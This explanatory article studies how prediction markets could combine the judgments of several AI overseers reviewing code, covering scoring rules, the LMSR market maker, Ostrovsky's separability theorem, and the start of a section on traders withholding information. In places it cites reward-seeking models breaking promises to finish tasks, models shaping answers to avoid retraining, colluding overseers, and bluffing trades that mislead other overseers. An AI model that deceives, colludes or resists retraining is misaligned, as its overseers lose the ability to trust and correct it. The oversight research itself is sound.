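# When markets can aggregate what several AI overseers know

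## How a market could combine the judgments of several AI overseers

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay according to the answer to a question. For example, a contract might pay 1 if a candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.60 is usually read as the traders' collective estimate that the candidate has about a 60% chance of winning. Several AI systems could similarly trade on whether a program written by another AI system has a fault, and whoever has to decide what to do with the program could use the price as an estimate of that probability.

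Such a market could help because AI systems now produce more work than people can check. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer at the AI company grew by 200% in a year, and review became the bottleneck. The company now has a team of AI agents review nearly every change. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, describes specialised agents that look for logic errors, security holes and other faults in the context of the whole codebase.

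Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call the general problem scalable oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving effective human feedback to models that may be superhuman. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists "ensembles of imperfect evaluators" among the weaker but trustworthy systems that might supervise a stronger one.

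Suppose one AI overseer (an AI system that judges another's work) has read the code that handles passwords, another has run the tests, and a third has the logs of the system that wrote the program. Each has a signal, meaning evidence that the others lack. The decision-maker, the person or institution that must accept or reject the program, wants the answer that the pooled information, all the signals together, would support. Asking the overseers to hand everything over may not work. There may be too much to read, and an overseer may not know which detail matters until it learns what the others found. An overseer may also have reasons to distort its report.

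A group of overseers can produce a single answer in several ways. In a vote, each overseer names an answer and the most common one wins. In an average, the decision-maker takes the mean of the probabilities they state, perhaps giving some overseers more weight. In a debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. In a market, the overseers trade a security, such as a contract that pays 1 if the program has a fault and 0 if it does not, and the last price serves as the group's forecast. Overseers in a market can react to one another, unlike those in a plain vote or average, because each sees how the price has moved and can infer something about what the others know.

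Some proposals fall between these categories. *AI safety via market making*, an early proposal that builds on debate, has one model predict what a human will finally think about a question while another writes text meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops the idea as an alternative to having a judge. The market below is simpler because someone eventually finds out whether the program has a fault and pays the traders accordingly. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that when nobody can find out, payment has to depend on someone's evaluation instead, which is a much harder design problem.

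### Scoring rules and the automated market maker

A decision-maker with one overseer and no market might pay the overseer an amount equal to the probability it gave to the answer that turned out to be true. This scheme rewards exaggeration. An overseer that believes there is a 70% chance of a fault expects a payment of 0.58 if it reports 0.7 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.70 if it reports certainty of a fault.

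A proper scoring rule is a payment rule without this defect: a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability it really believes. The logarithmic rule is one. It pays b ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the true answer, ln is the natural logarithm and b is a positive number that sets the scale. (The payment is never above zero, but adding a constant cures that and changes nothing else.) For an overseer that believes in a fault with probability r, the expected payment from reporting p is

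b [r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)].

The slope of this expression in p is b [r/p − (1 − r)/(1 − p)], which equals zero only at p = r. The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, is also proper. Both results assume that the forecaster is risk neutral, meaning that it maximises its average payment regardless of how much the payment varies.

The step from one forecaster to many is due to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets anyone replace the current forecast, provided they pay off the previous forecaster. Someone who moves the probability of the true answer from p to p′ collects b ln p′ and owes b ln p, which leaves

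b ln(p′/p).

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. A trader gains by moving the forecast towards the truth and loses by moving it away. Since the trader has no control over p, its best single trade is to set p′ to its own belief, as before.

Traders usually meet the LMSR as a shop that sells shares. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out the equivalence. A program, the automated market maker, sells Yes shares that pay 1 if there is a fault and No shares that pay 1 if there is none. With y Yes shares and n No shares outstanding, it computes a cost function

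C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and anyone who trades pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a very small purchase of Yes shares is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

so the prices of Yes and No always add up to 1 and behave as probabilities. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives C = y − b ln p. Someone who buys k Yes shares therefore pays k − b ln(p′/p). If the program does have a fault the shares pay k, and the profit is b ln(p′/p), which is Hanson's payment again.

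Traders don't need to find a partner, because the market maker always quotes a price. The market maker will usually lose money, and the decision-maker covers that loss as a subsidy for information. Hanson's chain of payments limits the subsidy. Each trader pays off the one before, so the total depends only on the opening and closing forecasts, not on the number of trades. With N possible answers and an even opening forecast, the loss cannot exceed b ln N, which is 69.3 for a yes-or-no question at b = 100. The maximum loss is higher if the opening forecast is uneven, since the true answer may be one that started out unlikely.

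The liquidity parameter b also sets how many shares a trader must buy to move the price. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.75 takes about 110 shares at b = 100 and about 1,100 at b = 1,000. With a larger b, the market pays traders more for the same information.

### A program in two parts

Suppose a program is faulty if and only if part A and part B both have a certain feature, such as relying on the other part to check the input. Each part has the feature with probability 1/2, independently. Reviewer A sees only part A, and reviewer B sees only part B. Both reviewers know this set-up. Let b be 100. Before anyone looks, the chance of a fault is 1/4, so the market opens at 0.25.

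Suppose both parts have the feature. Reviewer A finds it in part A, now believes in a fault with probability 0.5, and buys until the price is 0.5. Reviewer B has found it in part B, which alone would also put the probability at 0.5. But B can tell from the price that A found the feature too, because A would otherwise have driven the price to 0. So B buys until the price is 1. Reviewer A earns 100 ln(0.5/0.25) = 69.3, and reviewer B earns 100 ln(1/0.5) = 69.3.

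If only part A has the feature, reviewer A acts as before, and B, who knows there is no fault, sells until the price reaches 0. The true answer is "no fault", and its probability goes from 0.75 to 0.5 and then to 1. Reviewer A gets 100 ln(0.5/0.75), a loss of 40.5, and B earns 69.3.

| Parts with the feature | Average of private beliefs | Price path | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
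| A and B | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | +69.3 | +69.3 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | −40.5 | +69.3 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0 | +28.8 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | +28.8 | 0 |

Reviewer A made the best single trade available in the second row. After finding the feature, A had an even chance of gaining 69.3 or losing 40.5, for an average gain of 14.4. But a decision-maker who judged overseers by their profit on one question would mark A down here, even though A was honest.

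The subsidy is 138.6 in the first row and 28.8 in each of the others. The average is 56.2, which matches Hanson's result that, if the traders end up certain, the expected cost is b times the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the opening forecast. Before anyone looks, the first trader can expect to earn 21.6 of that average and the second 34.7. A reviewer who could choose when to trade might therefore prefer to wait, and the theory of withholding starts from this incentive.

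A price of exactly 1 is shorthand for a price very close to 1, because reaching 1 would take infinitely many shares. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran markets among three AI traders with b = 100. In two of the set-ups, the last two traders should in theory face the prices and payments in the first two rows, except that the benchmark price stops at 0.99995. Moving the price there from 0.5 takes 990 shares, which cost about 921. A reviewer that was sure enough to buy them would make a profit of 69 if it was right and lose the 921 if it was wrong.

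Averaging does badly in the case that matters most. When both parts have the feature, each reviewer privately believes 0.5, so the average is 0.5, but the program is certainly faulty. A vote does no better, because neither reviewer thinks a fault is more likely than not. Averaging has this weakness in general. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models forecasters who agree on the underlying probabilities but use different information, while the person combining their forecasts sees only the numbers. In a related model, *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that even the best weighted average is under-confident, especially when the forecasters' information differs a great deal.

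The usual remedy is to move the average closer to 0 or 1, and the right amount depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Even a sensible formula can give the wrong answer. If the decision-maker treats the two findings as independent, each one triples the odds of a fault, from 1:3 to 1:1 to 3:1, which gives a probability of 0.75.

The two reports of 0.5 together contain the information, since a decision-maker who understood exactly how the program could fail would infer from them that it is certain to have a fault. The market moves that inference from the decision-maker to reviewer B, who is paid for getting it right. This helps when the overseers understand the work better than the decision-maker does, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. But it depends on B drawing the inference and on the security having the right form (separability, in the theory).

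### What payment means for an AI system

An AI system normally has nothing to spend money on, so whoever builds the market has to decide what form the payment takes. The theory assumes that traders maximise their expected payment, so how well it applies depends on that form.

Payment can be a training reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward, and the reward can be a proper scoring rule. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to give an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. On the question set used for training, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, against 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and accuracy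 was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other question sets, the gap was 0.21 against 0.46. The scoring rule therefore changed what the model reported, though the benefit was smaller on unfamiliar questions.

The logarithmic rule is harder to train on because the penalty for a confident mistake is unbounded. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) still uses a logarithmic reward. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, notes that the rule is no longer exactly proper if the probabilities have a floor. Damani and colleagues found that adding a logarithmic score to a reward for correctness can favor a certainly wrong answer over an honest attempt. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. This problem arises only when the model chooses the answer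 it is betting on, so it does not affect a reviewer of somebody else's program.

Training a model on a reward also does not guarantee that it will pursue reward. It may only have picked up habits that were rewarded in training. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%.

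The late version is much closer to the trader in the economic theorems, which works out which trades are profitable and makes them. It is also the most likely to exploit any gap between what the market rewards and what the decision-maker wants. An overseer that acts from habit poses less of that risk, but a proof about profit-maximising traders is little guide to how it will behave in an unfamiliar market.

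In other designs, the payment is only a score that determines influence. The agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) start with $100 each and trade on an LMSR by a fixed rule. An agent bets only if its stated confidence exceeds the price, and it spends a share of its wealth equal to the difference, up to 95%. Agents that have been right have more to spend on later questions, so money acts as a weight on each agent's opinion but not as an incentive. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) connect the two roles in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. Each model reports a probability and a wager, the wagers serve as weights in an average, and the payouts train the part of the system that sets the wagers.

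The cheapest version of payment is an instruction. Galanis told some AI traders to maximise their expected payoff in the current round and others to maximise the sum over all rounds. One transcript shows how far an instruction can be from an incentive. The trader correctly worked out a belief of 0.75 when the price was 0.50. It then bought 534 shares for about £465, which pushed the price to about 0.995, and explained that this was "still below my true belief". By its own belief the purchase had an expected loss of about £65, whereas stopping at 0.75 would have given an expected gain of £13. (The answer turned out to be Yes, so it made £69 anyway.)

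Bets of pretend money can still be informative. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), models bet a fictional currency, at even odds, on whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Their predictions were 81.5% accurate with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be chance. But predictions backed by 40,000 coins or more were right 168 times out of 170, while those backed by 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time. At even odds, a risk-neutral profit-maximiser would have bet the maximum of 100,000 coins on its surest predictions until it ran out. The bet sizes were a useful measure of confidence partly because the models did not behave like the profit-maximising traders the theory assumes.

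### Why alignment researchers turn to economics

Economists have long studied how to get information from people who know more than the person asking and may not want to share it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants to use that work. It published its questions in August 2025 as *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the call for a research fund. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The hope is that an argument about incentives will still hold as models improve, whereas a finding about how today's models behave might not.

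In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI asks what AI models will choose to reveal as they become more strategic, and whether a mechanism can get more information out of a model that is trying to mislead. It also notes that an employer cannot rewrite what an employee wants, whereas a developer can retrain a model in response to what it said. A model that knows this may choose its answers to avoid being retrained. In a market of overseers, a trader may therefore have more at stake than the payment on one question.

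The institute also asks what "independence" has to mean when a safety method relies on independent models. It could mean at least two things. One is that the models do not collude. Collusion may be easier for AI systems than for people if the systems can show each other their code or reasoning. The other is that the models do not make the same mistakes, and here the evidence is discouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate as a judge, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent judges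 would.

Those judges all looked at the same material. In the program example, the market would have had something to combine even if the two reviewers had been copies of one model, because each had seen a different part. If nine overseers read the same code and share a blind spot, trading can't reveal what they all missed.

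## Theory: when the price ends up carrying everything the traders know

Trading can only combine evidence that the overseers already have. At best, it achieves full revelation, where the final price equals the value the security would have if the traders pooled all their signals. In the two-part program this took two trades, because reviewer B could tell from one price what reviewer A had seen. Economists can now say fairly exactly when full revelation happens in general, provided that the traders reason perfectly.

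### Agreement, trade and the cost of finding out

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people, which no planner could collect, but he gave no precise conditions for this to work. The first mathematical results came later and were about agreement between people rather than trade.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational agents started from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have different evidence (summarised in *Designing Informative Securities*, Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012).

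*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) models this as a conversation in which two people take turns stating a probability, and each revises after hearing the other. They always end in agreement. They may first repeat the same conflicting numbers for many rounds, but each can still learn from the fact that the other hasn't revised. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence, and traders in a market can likewise settle on a price that doesn't reflect everything they know.

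Using money creates two further problems. First, if one overseer offers to sell a contract at 0.60, a careful buyer will wonder what the seller has seen. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that this suspicion can stop trade altogether. If risk-averse traders start from a position that no exchange could improve for all of them, new private information never creates a trade they would all accept. Rational overseers in that position would therefore not bet against one another.

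Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the other problem in 1980. Gathering information takes resources, which for an AI overseer include the computing time it spends reading code. If the price already reveals everything, a trader can learn it from the price and has no reason to spend those resources. But if nobody gathers information, the price has none to reveal.

An automated market maker that expects to lose money eases both problems. A trader's profit no longer has to come from another trader who should have refused the trade, because the decision-maker pays it. The market maker also credits each trader for the price change it causes, before anyone else can react to the new price. In the two-part program, both reviewers could expect a profit, so each would study its part as long as that cost less than the profit. The remedy is only partial, because if two overseers could study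 the same part, only the first to trade would profit and the other would do better not to study it. The decision-maker would then lose a second review of that part.

### Ostrovsky's theorem

A subsidy gets traders to trade, but it does not guarantee that they end up at the pooled answer. In a small market each trader affects the price and knows it, so it may hold back or bluff. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes formal progress on this question as very slow until Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, answered it for a large class of securities. The model has these parts:

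- There is a finite set Ω of states. A state ω is a full description of everything that bears on the question. The two-part program has four: both parts have the feature, only A has it, only B has it, or neither does.
- The security pays X(ω) in state ω.
- Each trader i has a partition Πᵢ, which divides the states into groups. The trader learns which group contains the true state, written Πᵢ(ω), and nothing more. Reviewer A can tell "both" and "only A" from "only B" and "neither". All the traders' signals together identify the state.
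- The traders have a common prior P, the probabilities they all held before seeing their signals, and they are risk neutral.
- The market maker posts an opening forecast y₀, and the traders take turns replacing it, in a fixed order and without end. Everyone sees every forecast. When the true value x* comes out, a trader who moved the forecast from yₖ₋₁ to yₖ receives s(yₖ, x*) − s(yₖ₋₁, x*), where s is a strictly proper scoring rule ("strictly" because no other report does as well as the true expectation). Later payments may count for less, by a constant discount factor per turn.

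Full revelation means that the forecast converges in probability to X(ω): pick any margin of error, and the chance that the forecast misses by more than that shrinks to zero. Whether this happens depends on one property of the security. It is non-separable if there are a probability distribution P over the states and a number v such that

1. P gives positive probability to at least one state in which X(ω) ≠ v, and
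2. E[X | Πᵢ(ω)] = v for every trader i and every state ω with P(ω) > 0.

A security is non-separable if some set of beliefs would lead every trader to the same estimate v, whatever each had seen, even though v might be wrong. Otherwise it is separable.

Ostrovsky proved that if the security is separable, the forecast converges to the true value in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no trader could expect to earn more by changing its own). This holds for every common prior, every strictly proper scoring rule and every opening forecast. If the security is non-separable, at least one prior has an equilibrium in which the forecast does not always converge to the true value. The proof of this second result starts from the beliefs in the definition and has every trader keep announcing v.

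Because the theorem covers every equilibrium, bluffing may delay the price from reaching the truth but cannot prevent it forever. The theorem puts no limit on the length of the delay. Chen and colleagues showed that the same condition determines whether myopic traders reach the pooled answer, which they do in a finite number of rounds when it holds. One technical gap is that Ostrovsky did not prove that an equilibrium exists when traders can name any price. With a finite grid of prices and some discounting, one does exist, and the forecast ends up close to the true value.

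### Why a wrong price cannot last

An observer who shares the traders' prior and knows their strategies, but sees only the prices, would update their probabilities after each trade. The expected change is always zero, since otherwise the observer would already have made it. The probabilities are therefore a martingale, and a martingale that stays between fixed limits, as probabilities do, converges with probability 1.

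Suppose the observer's beliefs settle while two states with different values of the security both remain possible. Because the security is separable, at least one trader's private estimate must sometimes differ from the observer's. Ostrovsky shows that this trader can expect to gain at least some fixed amount from a single trade, whatever the current price. Because the beliefs have settled, this opportunity recurs.

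Under the LMSR, however, all the traders together can never collect more than the market maker's maximum loss. A trader's expected earnings from all its remaining turns must therefore shrink towards zero, and at some point they fall below the fixed gain on offer. A trader who passes up that gain is then not maximising its earnings, so the strategies were not an equilibrium.

The observer must therefore end up certain of the security's value, and must be right, because beliefs formed this way cannot be certain of a falsehood except with probability zero. If the price were still somewhere else, any trader could profit by moving it, and the same contradiction follows. (Ostrovsky treats discounted payments with a similar sum.)

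Nobody can check every possible prior one by one, so Ostrovsky gives an equivalent test, due to Peter DeMarzo and Costis Skiadas. For every number v, it must be possible to assign points λᵢ to each thing that trader i might see, such that in every state with X(ω) ≠ v,

(X(ω) − v) × Σᵢ λᵢ(Πᵢ(ω)) > 0.

The traders' points must add up to a positive number wherever the security is worth more than v, and to a negative number wherever it is worth less. This rules out a false consensus. If all the traders agreed on v, then X − v would average zero given what any one of them had seen. It would still average zero after being multiplied by that trader's points, and so would the sum of these products across traders. But that sum is positive in every state where X differs from v, so the traders must assign those states zero probability.

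In the two-part program, finding the feature scores 1 point and not finding it scores −2. The total is 2 if both parts have the feature, −1 if one does and −4 if neither does. Only the faulty program has a positive total, so these scores pass the test for any v between 0 and 1. The test is also passed by scoring every signal 1 when v is at or below 0 and −1 when v is at or above 1, so the security is separable.

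### The program with mismatched units

Now suppose a program is faulty if one of its two parts uses metric units and the other imperial. Each part is independently metric with probability 0.5, and each reviewer sees only one part. Whichever units reviewer A finds in part A, part B uses the other units with probability 0.5, so reviewer A still puts the probability of a fault at 0.5. Reviewer B does too, for the same reason. The price therefore never moves from 0.5, even though the reviewers' combined information determines whether the program is faulty.

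If the market opened at 0.3, reviewer A would move it to 0.5 whatever it had seen, so nobody would learn anything from the trade. One word from A ("metric") would be enough to determine whether there is a fault, but a trader in this market can only express an estimate of the chance of a fault, and A's evidence does not change that estimate. To pass the points test, the two mismatched combinations would need positive totals and the two matched ones negative totals. This is impossible because each pair uses all four point values exactly once, so the sum of all four would have to be both positive and negative.

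Chen and colleagues adapt this structure from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis into an election story. One trader knows whether a candidate will win Iowa, and the other knows only whether winning Iowa helps or hurts. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) expresses the same structure with the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

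This failure does not require even odds. Suppose an AI system reports which of ten files it changed, and one overseer reads the report while another reads the log. If each file is equally likely and the report is false 10% of the time whichever file is involved, both overseers put the chance of a false report at 0.1 regardless of what they read. The price stays at a fairly reassuring 0.1 even when the report and the log together prove that the report is false. A single yes-or-no contract can therefore be useless for checking what a system says against what it did, which is a basic task in oversight.

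Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such failures have probability zero if the prior is picked at random. To see why, let part B be metric with probability 0.51 and leave part A at 0.5. Reviewer A's estimate of the chance of a fault now depends on part A. It is 0.49 if part A is metric and 0.51 if it is imperial.

| Part A | Part B | Price after A trades | Price after B trades |
|---|---|---|---|
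| Metric | Metric | 0.49 | 0 |
| Metric | Imperial | 0.49 | 1 |
| Imperial | Metric | 0.51 | 1 |
| Imperial | Imperial | 0.51 | 0 |

A price move of one hundredth is enough for reviewer B to infer exactly what A saw, and B then moves the price to the true value. If B goes first, it has nothing to add and leaves the price at 0.5, but it can make the same inference after A trades and correct the price on its next turn.

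This would be a fragile basis for a real market. With b = 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.51 takes four shares, so a trader who buys four shares by mistake, or for some other reason, sends the same message. Much larger errors occurred in the experiment by Galanis, where a few markets of AI traders priced the security near 1 when it was worth 0, or near 0 when it was worth 1.

The rewards are also lopsided. Reviewer A can expect to earn 0.02 from its trade, while reviewer B earns about 69.3 on average by acting on A's trade. A's expected reward falls with the square of the tilt, so at odds of 0.501 it would be 0.0002, and almost any cost of reading the code would deter A.

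Reviewer B also has to know which way the odds lean. Suppose A thinks part B was slightly more likely to be metric, while Reviewer B assumes that A thinks the opposite. Reviewer B will then draw the opposite conclusion from A's trade and drive the price to the wrong extreme. With most securities, a small disagreement about the prior causes a small error, but here it causes complete confidence in the wrong answer.

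A might do this to B on purpose. Trading to the wrong side of 0.5 costs A only 0.06 in expectation, and if the trade misleads B, A can make a large profit by correcting the price afterwards. Ostrovsky's result for non-separable securities under almost any prior covers only equilibria in which no trader randomises. He leaves open whether it holds when traders do randomise, as bluffers usually need to.

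So the theory still holds in the 0.51 case, but that does little to help a decision-maker. Feigenbaum and colleagues list imprecise prices, irrational traders and differing priors as open problems for their model. Until someone solves them, it seems safer to distrust any contract on which the overseers' private estimates would barely differ while the answer was still open.

### Which oversight questions are separable

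Ostrovsky identifies two broad families of separable securities. In one, the payoff equals the lowest, highest, median or any other ranked value among the traders' signals. This family includes Arrow–Debreu securities, which pay 1 in a single state and 0 in all others. Securities on "every part passed its check" and "at least one overseer found a serious fault" both belong to this family.

The other family consists of sums of signals, and anything that only rises or only falls as the sum rises. If each overseer ran some of the tests, a contract on the total number of failures qualifies, and so does one that pays 1 if the total exceeds ten. For yes-or-no securities in which each trader holds one bit of information, Feigenbaum and colleagues found that a myopic market reaches the right answer under every prior if and only if the payoff is a weighted threshold function. Such a function gives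 each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that equal 1, and pays 1 if the total reaches a fixed level.

Questions about whether two things match fall outside that boundary. Suppose two parts of a program may each release the same block of memory. If both do, the program may crash, and if neither does, it leaks memory. The program is sound only if exactly one of them does, which is the units problem again. *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market* (2020) shows that markets can still price such parity securities correctly under some priors. (Confusingly, it calls them "separable", a different use of the word from Ostrovsky's.)

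A question can also fail even when every weakness an overseer finds makes the program worse. Ostrovsky notes in his slides on the theorem that payoffs which increase in the signals are separable with two traders but may not be with more. Suppose a program is unsafe if parts A and B are both weak, or if parts C and D both are. Each part has its own reviewer, and the weak parts are equally likely to be A and B, C and D, A and C, or B and D. The program is unsafe in the first two cases and safe in the other two. Each reviewer puts the chance that the program is unsafe at 0.5, whether or not it finds a weakness. This prior is contrived, and if the weaknesses were independent, the reviewers would have something to trade on. A decision-maker can avoid the risk by listing two contracts, one for each dangerous pair, because each contract is separable.

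Separability also depends on how the evidence is divided. If one overseer reads both parts of the program whose units don't match, the same contract becomes separable, because that overseer knows the answer. A decision-maker who assigns the work can therefore give one overseer both sides of an interface, or both the report and the log.

Far fewer securities are reliable when it is not known which trader has seen what. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026) proved in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that only two kinds of security are separable however the information is divided. One pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest. The other pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another and a middle amount everywhere else. Even a security that pays the number of faults can fail to be separable. Suppose there are 0, 1, 2 or 3 faults,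 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. One trader knows whether the number is even, and the other knows whether it is one of the two extremes. Both always expect 1.5 faults, although together they know the exact number.

### Choosing better securities

Chen and colleagues study which securities the decision-maker should list. They call a set of securities informative if it is separable and its final prices determine the probability of the event of interest. Separability alone is not enough, because a contract that always pays 1 is always priced correctly but gives no information about the event.

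A second contract that pays 1 if part A is metric solves the units problem. Reviewer A moves that contract's price to 0 or 1, and reviewer B then uses it to move the price of the fault contract to 0 or 1. Reviewer A now earns 69.3 for its evidence instead of 0.02, and the decision-maker pays twice as much. But the decision-maker has to realise that units might matter and list a question that is of no interest in itself. This is hard when the overseers understand the work better than the decision-maker does.

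A complete market, with one contract for every state, is informative about every event, however the information is divided among the traders. But a program with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 states, so its complete market would need that many contracts. Chen and colleagues proved that a market for a single event still needs many securities if it must be informative under every possible division of information. The number of independent securities must be at least one less than the number of states in which the event happens or the number in which it does not, whichever is smaller. If half the program's states are faulty and the event is a fault, the minimum is 524,287.

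If the decision-maker knows what each trader can see, a single coded security is enough. For the units problem, the security could pay 1 if part A is imperial, plus 2 if part B is. Its payoff is a weighted sum of the signals, so it is separable, and a final price of 1 or 2 means a mismatch. But this amounts to asking each reviewer which units it saw, and a decision-maker who knew enough to write the contract could have asked directly. The market would still reward the reviewers for answering truthfully, but not for working out what the evidence means.

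Picking the smallest informative set from a list of natural contracts falls between these two cases. Chen and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### Letting the overseers look further

A stuck price might move again if a trader gathered more information, and Galanis and Mikhalishchev add this option to Ostrovsky's model. Before each trade, a trader may buy a signal R at a cost of c × K(R), where K measures how informative the signal is and c scales the cost. For an AI overseer, buying a signal could mean running another test or reading another overseer's part of the code. The market now gets stuck only at beliefs where all the traders agree on a price that may be wrong and none of them thinks any signal is worth buying for its next trade. If no such beliefs exist, every equilibrium leads to full revelation.

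In the example with up to three faults, suppose there are no faults and the first trader runs a test that is always positive when there are no faults and positive half the time otherwise. The result is positive, so the trader lowers its estimate from 1.5 to 1.2. The second trader knows that the number is 0 or 3. With three faults, the first trader would have stayed at 1.5 whatever the test showed, so the number must be 0. One trader's weak test was enough to reveal the exact number, but it also let the second trader profit without paying for anything, which is the problem Grossman and Stiglitz described.

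Galanis and Mikhalishchev conclude that when signals are cheap, almost all securities aggregate the traders' information, regardless of who knows what. "Almost all" refers to securities that pay a different amount in every state, but a yes-or-no contract pays only two amounts. If at least two states make the answer yes and at least two make it no, the contract belongs to a class for which they prove that, under some division of information and at any signal cost above zero, there are beliefs at which the market stays stuck. Most contracts a decision-maker would naturally write are in this class, including the one on mismatched units.

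The lasting damage is limited to cases where the reviewers are already nearly certain. At even odds and b = 100, learning the units of the other part would be worth 69.3 to a reviewer, enough to justify quite an expensive check. But if both reviewers put the chance of a fault at 0.001, finding out for sure is worth only 0.79, so neither will make a check that costs 1. The price is then right 999 times in 1,000, which may be fine for ordinary bugs, but an overseer looking for rare sabotage needs to catch the one remaining case. The decision-maker can raise b, which increases both the reward for every check and the subsidy in proportion.

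### What the theorem assumes

Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to meet, but the rest need more care. For the easy ones, an operator can publish every price, fix the scoring rule in advance and run many rounds, since AI overseers can trade at any hour.

- The traders share a common prior. Copies of one model probably come closest, but they also tend to share blind spots. Models from different companies may disagree about how common a fault is before they have read a line of code.
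- Everyone knows what each trader was in a position to see, and nobody misreads its own evidence. This is doubtful for systems that sometimes overlook a fault or invent one. Geanakoplos (1989) found that some results on agreement and speculation survive certain errors in processing information, but only if the agents never rule out the true state.
- The traders can draw long chains of inference from prices. Galanis's AI traders did worse as the chains grew longer, even though every security was separable.
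- The traders are risk neutral and care only about what this market pays them. Training may not produce such traders, and one that wants a program approved for other reasons may accept a loss. Aversion to unknown odds can also block full revelation of a separable security, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev note.
- The traders' pooled information settles the question. When it does not, the version of the theorem that Chen and colleagues state still takes the price to the best estimate the pool supports, which may be a poor one.
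- Someone eventually establishes the true value and pays accordingly. For work that people cannot check, this may be the hardest condition to meet.
- Trading continues for as long as it takes. A real market closes, and a trader that profits by waiting may still be holding back its evidence when it does.

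## Theory: when traders hold back what they know

Under Ostrovsky's theorem, the price of a separable security eventually reaches the pooled answer, but traders may delay or bluff along the way. A decision-maker who has to accept or reject a program by a deadline needs to know how long that takes. The time depends mostly on how the traders' signals are related, and economists have worked out the timing for two common kinds of evidence.

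A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for one report, but not for a series of reports by the same trader. Suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Call the opening forecast p₀ and the forecasts after the three trades p₁, p₂ and p₃, and let s(p) be the score of forecast p once the answer is out. Alice's total payment is

[s(p₁) − s(p₀)] + [s(p₃) − s(p₂)].

Alice maximizes the expected values of s(p₁) and s(p₃) by reporting honestly. But she also has to pay s(p₂), the score of Bob's forecast, and Bob chooses that forecast after seeing her first one. If her first trade leaves him badly informed, she pays less and so earns more by correcting his forecast. The proof that honesty is best for a single report doesn't cover this effect, because a trader with one turn can't gain from it.

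### The Alice–Bob–Alice game

This three-trade market is the smallest in which a trader can profit by holding back information. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* that solving this case has often been the key step towards results for any number of traders.

Suppose Alice and Bob review the two-part program, which is faulty if both parts have a certain feature. Alice reads part A and Bob reads part B. The market opens at 0.25, with b set to 100. If Alice trades honestly on her first turn, she expects to earn 21.6. Bob then expects to earn 34.7, and his trade leaves her nothing to correct.

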